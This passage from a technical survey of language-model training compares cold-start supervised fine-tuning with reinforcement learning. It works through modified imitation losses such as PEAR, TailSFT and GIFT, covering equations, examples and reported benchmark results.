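$$J^*-J(\bar\pi_T)\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}}\right).$$

$J$ is the average reward on the original problems, $J^*$ is its best possible value, $T$ is the number of updates, and $N$ is the number of rollouts per update. $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\mu$ is a model that reproduces the successful traces, $\bar\pi_T$ is the average of the students over training, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions available for predicting future reward. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$.

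The KL term is at most about $\log R$ if each success took at most $R$ attempts to find. This bound is 9.2 for $R=10{,}000$, and a problem that takes 100 times as many attempts raises it by only 4.6. Plain RL has to find the success again by chance, which in the worst case takes a number of rollouts exponential in the length of the solution. The proof is for an idealised algorithm that samples openings from everywhere in the traces, whereas the experiments used three fixed openings per problem and a simpler update.

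The method matched the accuracy of SFT followed by RL on the training problems with half the compute, even counting the compute used to find the first successes. Its final accuracy was more than 45 points higher for the Llama student and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. On AIME 2025, its pass@1 was 12 points higher than with SFT followed by RL. Openings from Qwen worked about as well for the Llama student as its own did, so a teacher can also supply them.

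At first, about 90 per cent of the student's answers to one problem used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which many of the openings mentioned. That share fell steadily during RL, while a different theorem that had appeared in under 2 per cent of answers became common, so the student wasn't simply copying its hints.

SFT on the same successful traces led to the loss of variety that earlier sections described. The student's entropy fell sharply, then dropped to as little as 0.01 nats during RL. Pass@1 improved, but pass@64 began to fall after about 100 steps of RL. The student had written these traces, so a teacher's unfamiliar style can't have caused the loss of variety.

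SFT followed by RL was still the strongest baseline that Setlur and colleagues tested on the training problems. Even on these problems, which were chosen to be nearly impossible for the student, RL worked better after SFT than without it, although SFT made the student's outputs less varied.

### Why a cold start can win on accuracy and still lose rare solutions

Limozin and colleagues recommend SFT before RL, and the two studies of hints warn against it, but they tested different things, including different amounts of imitated text. Limozin and colleagues' students imitated about 46,000 distinct traces, and their entropy stayed fairly level during RL. Setlur and colleagues' student imitated 1,000, one for each problem, few enough to memorise. Setlur and colleagues accept that more traces would help, but each extra successful trace takes a lot of sampling. The student in *AceReason-Nemotron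 1.1* that imitated 2.2 million traces still gained from RL at pass@128.

The RL problems also differed. Limozin and colleagues' Qwen student earned over 80 per cent of the possible reward when RL began, so losing a rare method would have reduced its reward only slightly. The hint studies used problems that the starting model had never solved in 128 or 512 attempts, where rare methods are the only source of reward.

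Average accuracy wouldn't reveal a loss of rare solutions. For the smaller benchmarks, Limozin and colleagues averaged 32 attempts per problem, which makes pass@1 less noisy but doesn't measure coverage. Suppose a student's success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.65 on 90 problems and falls from 0.02 to 0.001 on ten others. Its average accuracy rises from 45 to 59 per cent, but its pass@64 falls from 97 to 91 per cent overall and from 73 to 6 per cent on the ten hard problems. The published scores for the corrected pipeline don't show whether it lost rare solutions in this way.

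A bug in the baselines is a less likely explanation for the conflict. Qu and colleagues ran SFT with TRL, which the DeepSpeed bug can affect, but the bug appears only when the optimiser is in main memory, and nothing in their published settings suggests that it was.

Developers can also combine a cold start with hints. Setlur and colleagues' Llama student had already imitated a large public collection of reasoning traces before their experiments. A second, much smaller round of SFT on 1,000 traces made its entropy collapse, while hints raised its accuracy without that round. If a student has had a sound cold start, hints like these let developers keep training it on problems it still never solves, without having it imitate more text.

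## Changing the imitation loss to protect exploration

A separate cold start seems to make better use of teacher traces than mixing them into RL, but it can still leave the student with too little variety. Ordinary SFT pushes every teacher token towards a probability of 1, even tokens the student already writes reliably and tokens that lead into reasoning it can't continue. Several groups have kept the two stages but changed how much each token or trace counts in the SFT loss. They disagree about which part of the loss causes the harm.

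### PEAR: weighting tokens by what comes next

Zhang, Xu and colleagues blame text that the student couldn't have continued by itself. Their method, PEAR, multiplies the ordinary SFT loss on each token by a weight that depends on what the teacher wrote afterwards:

$$w_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_j\mid q,\tau_{<j})}{\pi_D(\tau_j\mid q,\tau_{<j})}.$$

$T$ is the length of the trace, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_D$ is the teacher. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.999, which lowers a token's weight by about 10 per cent at 100 places from the end and by about 63 per cent at 1,000 places.

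In the paper's example, the teacher writes token A, then B with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.8, so it follows A with B and C 72 per cent of the time. Suppose the student would give B and C probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and so would write B and C after A 6 per cent of the time. Ignoring the discount, the weight on A is 0.06/0.72, or 0.083. The weight on B is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the weight on C is 1 because nothing comes after it. SFT then barely strengthens A, since a student that wrote A would rarely get to C.

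The weight leaves out the token's own probability, so on the nested-root problem, a student that almost never writes "Let" can still learn to write it, provided it can do the algebra that follows. Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting each token by its own ratio, which would suppress "Let". With Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on mathematics after RL was 18 per cent with that version, 23 per cent with plain SFT and 26 per cent with PEAR.

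The ratios come from off-policy evaluation, a set of techniques for estimating how one policy would perform from samples of another. They make SFT resemble RL. Suppose the weight covered the whole trace exactly, and the traces were all the teacher's correct answers. With $r(y)$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average update would be proportional to

$$\sum_y \pi_D(y)\,r(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_D(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y),$$

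which is the direction that raises the student's own success rate fastest. This would also bring in RL's main weakness, because a solution the student almost never writes would get almost no weight, and such solutions are the main reason for a cold start.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues limit the effect of any one token by clipping the logarithm of each ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3, which keeps the ratio between 0.92 and 1.35. In the example, both ratios would rise to 0.92, and the weight on A would be 0.85 instead of 0.083. Apart from the discount, a weight becomes small only when the student disagrees with the teacher over many tokens. Fifty tokens at the lower limit would reduce it to 0.018.

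For the puzzle experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote about 100,000 correct traces for SynLogic, a collection of logic games, and each student trained on them for one pass. The largest gain came when the RL stage used a different collection, Enigmata. The table shows accuracy on Enigmata puzzles that the students had not trained on.

| Student | RL alone (%) | SFT, then RL (%) | PEAR, then RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
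| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

The 25-point gain for the 1.7-billion-parameter student is an outlier, since the other three gained 5 to 10 points. In mathematics, average accuracy after RL similarly rose by 4 to 6 points for three students and by 25 points, from 14 to 39 per cent, for DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Zhang and colleagues explain that this student had learned from a teacher in another model family, so its text differed more from the new traces. They don't report how it performs with RL alone, so PEAR may have mostly limited the damage from a second cold start that this student didn't need.

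Results on SynLogic itself are less clear. After RL, Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.0 per cent if it had first been trained with PEAR, 30.0 with plain SFT, and 42.75 with SFT plus a small KL penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of 80 puzzles, so PEAR's lead over the much simpler KL penalty is about two puzzles. Another PEAR run scored 22.5, below plain SFT, while a version that gives one weight to each block of eight tokens scored 68.75. The versions vary so much that it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from PEAR's basic idea.

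Zhang and colleagues use the same experiment to argue that pass@k at large $k$ can rank SFT losses wrongly. The loss with the highest pass@128 before RL, 60 per cent, finished at 21.25 per cent, while plain SFT had the lowest, 20 per cent, and finished at 30 per cent. But plain SFT's pass@8 was 27.5 per cent, higher than its pass@128. Extra attempts can't reduce the number of problems solved, so the two columns must come from different measurements, which weakens the case against pass@k. Kang and colleagues, who found pass@64 a good predictor, compared only students trained with the ordinary loss. Pass@k may therefore be useful for comparing students trained with the same loss but not for comparing different losses.

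### TailSFT: skipping traces that have already improved

Malladi and colleagues blame continued training on traces that the student has already learned. Once a response is likely enough to turn up in a few attempts, making it more likely doesn't improve coverage and may take probability from other responses. TailSFT stops training on such traces as follows:

1. Before SFT starts, run the pretrained model over every trace and record its average loss per token.
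2. At each training step, measure the student's current loss on each trace in a small batch.
3. Subtract the recorded loss, and drop the traces whose loss has fallen the most.
4. Update the student on the remaining traces in the ordinary way.

In some runs they dropped a quarter of every batch, and in others they steadily raised the share dropped from zero to a half during training.

TailSFT compares the current loss on each trace with its starting loss, which affects which traces it drops. Suppose the loss has fallen from 0.90 to 0.40 on one trace and from 0.30 to 0.25 on another. TailSFT drops the first trace because its loss has fallen much more. A filter that used only the current loss would drop the second, even though the student has learned little from it.

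The graph task described earlier shows how filtering can help. A rule determines which of the eight valid paths SFT rewards, but it is hard to work out from the graph and is reversed for a minority of graphs. If that minority is a quarter, a student that always follows the majority rule has a pass@1 of 0.75. Its pass@8 is also 0.75, because it repeats the same mistake on the reversed graphs. A student that can't tell the two kinds of graph apart and gives each rule's path a probability of 0.5 has a pass@1 of only 0.5 but a pass@8 of 0.996. Standard SFT moved the student towards the majority path, while filtering kept both paths available.

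Two simpler filters that used only the current loss did slightly better than TailSFT on this task. Every graph starts with the same room for improvement, a loss of $\log 8$, so subtracting the starting loss adds noise but no information.

Malladi and colleagues' theorem applies when the starting model does carry information about the ideal student. They assume that the ideal student is the pretrained model with its wrong responses removed, so its correct responses keep their relative frequencies. Under that assumption, a filter relative to the starting model can always be tuned to give coverage at least as good as ordinary SFT or any fixed-threshold filter. In some cases its coverage is strictly better, and a fixed threshold can be worse than no filter.

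For example, suppose the pretrained model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.2 and by method B with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails. The ideal student uses A two thirds of the time and B one third. If three sampled traces contain A once and B twice, ordinary SFT teaches the student to use B two thirds of the time. A filter that stops training on each method once the method's probability reaches 3.33 times its starting value gives the ideal result of 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B.

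The assumption excludes the cases where a teacher is most useful, such as when the teacher prefers the substitution and the student almost never uses it. The student's own preferences are then a poor guide to the ideal. The theorem also compares the best possible settings, which a developer would have to find by trial.

Malladi and colleagues tested TailSFT on OLMo-3 7B, a pretrained model, with one set of mathematics traces and three sets of code traces. It raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training set and benchmark, by up to 3.1 points in mathematics and 16.8 in code, while pass@1 rose about as often as it fell. They then ran GRPO from four matched pairs of checkpoints, with groups of four rollouts, and tested the mathematics pair on two benchmarks.

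| SFT traces and test | pass@16 before RL, SFT | pass@16 before RL, TailSFT | pass@1 after RL, SFT | pass@1 after RL, TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hardest level of MATH-500 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2022–2025 | 15.2 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 74.7 | 78.8 | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 75.3 | 78.7 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 81.2 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 76.3 |

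The TailSFT student finished 1.2 to 3.9 points ahead of the standard student in all five comparisons, even though it started RL with a lower pass@1 in the three coding comparisons. This is consistent with the view that coverage before RL matters more than accuracy.

Part of TailSFT's gain on two of the code sets, BigCode and Magicoder, may come from the learning rate, because the standard student trained at $3\times10^{-5}$ and the TailSFT student at $2\times10^{-5}$. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, the pass@16 gain for BigCode falls from 4.1 to 2.1 points when both students use the lower rate, though the gain for Magicoder hardly changes. An unfiltered student trained at $1\times10^{-5}$ did slightly better than TailSFT on both sets, at 79.5 against 78.8 for BigCode and 80.7 against 78.7 for Magicoder. It had a lower pass@1, but so did the TailSFT students that did better after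 RL. Malladi and colleagues didn't run RL from the students trained at $1\times10^{-5}$.

The 16.8-point gain has the same problem, because every filtered run used the lower learning rate. The gain is on CruxEval-O, where the model predicts a program's output, after training on BigCode. Dropping only one trace in eight gave 15.5 of those points, which is a lot for such a light filter. The mathematics and OpenCodeInstruct comparisons used equal learning rates, and their gains after RL were 1.2 to 2.6 points.

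TailSFT didn't always improve pass@16. With OpenCodeInstruct, pass@16 fell by 2.7 points on the HumanEval+ programming tasks and by 1.1 on LiveCodeBench. On OMEGA-500, a mathematics test, pass@16 hardly changed. Filtering also didn't always restore the pass@16 lost in SFT. On AIME, the pretrained model scored 20.9, higher than after either kind of SFT.

To predict where filtering will help, Malladi and colleagues measure how much coverage ordinary SFT loses on problems that the pretrained model sometimes solves. They convert the success rate on each problem before and after SFT into the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, then divide the total fall by the total rise. Suppose the pretrained model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, and SFT changes the rates to 2 and 30 per cent. Average accuracy rises from 10 to 16 per cent, but the chance of at least one success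 in 16 attempts falls by 0.54 on the first problem and rises by 0.18 on the second, so the ratio is about 3.

TailSFT improved coverage on these problems in 10 of the 11 combinations with a ratio above 1 and left it unchanged in the other. In the seven combinations with a ratio below 1, it improved coverage in four and reduced it in three. The check requires a complete run of ordinary SFT, so it is most useful to a developer who has already done one and is deciding whether to repeat it with filtering.

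### Stopping at peak diversity

A developer can also leave the loss unchanged and choose a different checkpoint. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* found that the SFT checkpoint with the best evaluation score was often not the best one for RL. The paper attributes this to distributional forgetting, in which the student drifts too far from the pretrained model's distribution even before it overfits in the usual sense.

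If SFT moves the student from squaring 90 per cent of the time to substituting 90 per cent of the time on the nested-root problem, the student will predict new traces from the same teacher better. The held-out loss therefore falls and shows no sign of overfitting, even though the student has nearly lost squaring as a method.

The researchers recommend stopping when the student's answers are most diverse, as measured by entropy or self-BLEU. BLEU is a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Self-BLEU compares a model's own samples with one another, so a lower score means more variety. For example, "square both sides twice" and "square both sides again" share two of their three word pairs, so they would count as similar. Entropy and self-BLEU both reflect wording, so they can also count two phrasings of one method as variety.

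On mathematics benchmarks, checkpoints at peak diversity consistently led to better models after RL than checkpoints chosen by accuracy. A peak within one run is also easier to use than a fixed cutoff, which did not transfer between models in Aphale and Liu's experiments. But their results give mixed support for choosing the peak. The highest-entropy checkpoint was the best starting point for the Qwen student, measured by peak score during RL, but the worst of four for the DeepSeek student.

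The researchers also built the idea into training with an adaptive early-stop loss (AESL). It works on single tokens and longer stretches of a trace, and balances learning new patterns against staying close to the pretrained model. Training can therefore finish on one stretch of a trace while continuing on another, which isn't possible with a single stopping point for the whole run. AESL led to better final models than diversity-based stopping.

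### GIFT: a softer target

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, change the target probabilities instead of choosing what to train on. Ordinary SFT sets the target to 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for every other token. GIFT starts from the pretrained model's probabilities, multiplies the one for the teacher's token by $e^b$, and rescales them all so that they add up to 1. If the pretrained model gave the teacher's token a probability of $p$, its target is

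$$\frac{e^b p}{1+(e^b-1)p}.$$

Suppose the pretrained model gives "Square" a probability of 0.90, "Note" 0.09 and "Let" 0.01, and the teacher wrote "Let". With $b=5$, the targets are 0.60 for "Let", 0.36 for "Square" and 0.04 for "Note". The student learns to prefer "Let", and "Square" stays ten times as likely as "Note".

This target is the distribution $q$ that maximises $b\,q(\tau_t)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $\tau_t$ is the teacher's token and $\pi_0$ is the pretrained model. RL with a KL penalty has the same form, a reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The number $b$ acts as an inverse temperature. As it grows, the penalty matters less and the target approaches that of ordinary SFT, which Zhao and colleagues therefore describe as the zero-temperature limit of their method.

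They argue that a zero-temperature cold start leaves RL no alternatives to explore. If SFT has reduced the probability of every token except the teacher's to zero, a KL penalty that ties RL to the SFT model becomes infinite if RL makes any of them possible again. With a finite $b$, SFT shifts the model part of the way toward the teacher's token, and RL can shift it the rest of the way. The algebra is exact only if RL also rewards the teacher's token, but in practice RL rewards correct final answers. Some developers also run RL with no KL penalty.

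In the main experiment, each student made six passes over 10,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces and then trained with GRPO on another 10,000 problems. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.6 per cent on four mathematics and two coding benchmarks if it had first been trained with GIFT, and 55.1 per cent if it had been trained with ordinary SFT. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.1 per cent with GIFT and 34.1 with SFT. On four tests of science and general knowledge, GIFT was ahead by 4.3 points for Qwen and 8.3 for Llama.

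Other methods besides GIFT can soften the target. Mixing in a little of the pretrained model's distribution gave Qwen 55.5 per cent at the best setting. Label smoothing gave 53.0 per cent, which is below ordinary SFT, and it also failed in Aphale and Liu's experiments.

Zhao and colleagues used $b=20$ for Qwen and $b=10$ for Llama. The table shows that these values soften most targets only a little, which makes the gains hard to explain.

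| Pretrained model's probability of the teacher's token | Target, $b=5$ | Target, $b=10$ | Target, $b=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.600 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.022 | 0.998 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00002 | 0.327 |

At $b=20$, GIFT differs noticeably from ordinary SFT only for tokens to which the pretrained model assigned a probability of about one in a hundred million or less. In the example above, the target for "Square" would be about 0.0000002, so the method would preserve almost none of the alternative. Two losses this similar should produce nearly identical students, so either a few extremely surprising tokens cause much of the harm in SFT, which the researchers don't test, or some of the 4.5-point gain comes from variation between runs.

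The measurements before RL are also mixed. GIFT raised the Qwen student's pass@8 on mathematics from 58.0 to 63.2, as expected of a method that protects variety. The Llama student's pass@8 was 44.9, against 44.3 for ordinary SFT, yet it gained 5 points after RL. Zhao and colleagues also chose $b$ from a small set of trial runs, scored by accuracy on mathematics benchmarks after RL. Ordinary SFT has no $b$ to tune, which gives GIFT a small advantage in the comparison.

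### Keeping open the choices that are already open

*Light-IF* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule to train models to follow complicated instructions. At each SFT step, it scores every teacher token by its loss minus $\alpha$ times the student's entropy at that position, and trains only on the highest-scoring tokens.

Suppose the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.1 at two positions, so the loss is 2.3 at both. At the first, it gives another token the remaining 0.9, and its entropy is 0.33. At the second, it spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens, and its entropy is 2.3. With $\alpha=1$, the scores are 1.98 and 0. The student therefore trains on the first position, where it strongly favors a different token, and skips the second, where the teacher's token is already one of several likely choices. Late in training, the tokens dropped for high entropy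 included "Now" and "considering", which can lead to many different lines of reasoning.

Their cold start used only 2,000 traces, and they also changed the RL stage by adding partial credit and a term that limits the drop in entropy. The full recipe's strong final results therefore can't show how much the SFT rule contributed.

### What each method costs

| Method | Change to SFT | Needed besides the traces |
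|---|---|---|
| PEAR | Weights each token by how well the student could follow the rest | The teacher's probability for every token it wrote |
| TailSFT | Skips traces whose loss has fallen most | The pretrained model's loss on each trace |
| Peak diversity | Stops when answers vary most | Entropy, or sampled answers, from many checkpoints |
| GIFT | Softens the target at every token | The pretrained model's full probabilities at every position |
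| Entropy-preserving SFT | Skips well-known tokens and open choices | Nothing more, because SFT already computes the student's probabilities |

PEAR's requirement, the teacher's token probabilities, is the hardest to meet, because companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal them. Zhang and colleagues show that another model can supply the probabilities instead. PEAR did as well on pass@1 with Qwen3-32B's probabilities as with those of Qwen3-8B, the teacher that wrote the traces. The researchers tested only Qwen3 models as substitutes. TailSFT needs only one extra pass over the data before training, while GIFT needs the pretrained model's output throughout training.

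PEAR and TailSFT also treat difficult text in opposite ways. If a trace contains a long argument that the student can't follow, PEAR gives little weight to the tokens that lead into it. TailSFT keeps the trace in training because the loss on it has hardly fallen. TailSFT is the better choice if the student can eventually learn the argument, and PEAR if it can't. Neither group compared its method with the other's.

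### Do they beat stopping earlier?

A developer who worries that SFT will narrow the student's exploration can make fewer passes over the data, lower the learning rate or start RL from an earlier checkpoint. All three are easy to try, so a new loss is worth using only if it works better than they do. The papers on PEAR, TailSFT and GIFT don't include that comparison.

PEAR's students made a single pass over their traces, so repeated passes can't have caused the harm that PEAR is meant to prevent. Zhang and colleagues didn't try stopping partway through that pass. Malladi and colleagues used a fixed number of passes for each dataset, from two to five. The closest they come to testing early stopping is the unfiltered student trained at the lowest learning rate, whose coverage before RL matched or beat TailSFT's.

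Zhao and colleagues started RL after six passes of SFT for every kind of SFT they tested. They chose six because Llama's validation loss was lowest there and Qwen's results hardly changed afterwards, so their baseline wasn't overtrained by the usual standard. But validation loss can stay low even when a student has lost methods that the teacher doesn't use, and for Kang and colleagues' Mistral student, more than two passes didn't further improve results after RL.

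The AESL paper reports that its loss did better than stopping early at peak diversity. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' weight averaging and neuron reset only caught up on mathematics with a student that had stopped at two passes. The two results come from different models and methods.

A fair test would save checkpoints throughout ordinary SFT at several learning rates, choose one by pass@k or held-out loss, and give it the same RL as a student trained with the modified loss. Both methods would need the same number of tuning runs. Several of the gains reported here are only 1 to 5 points, so a better-tuned baseline could remove them.
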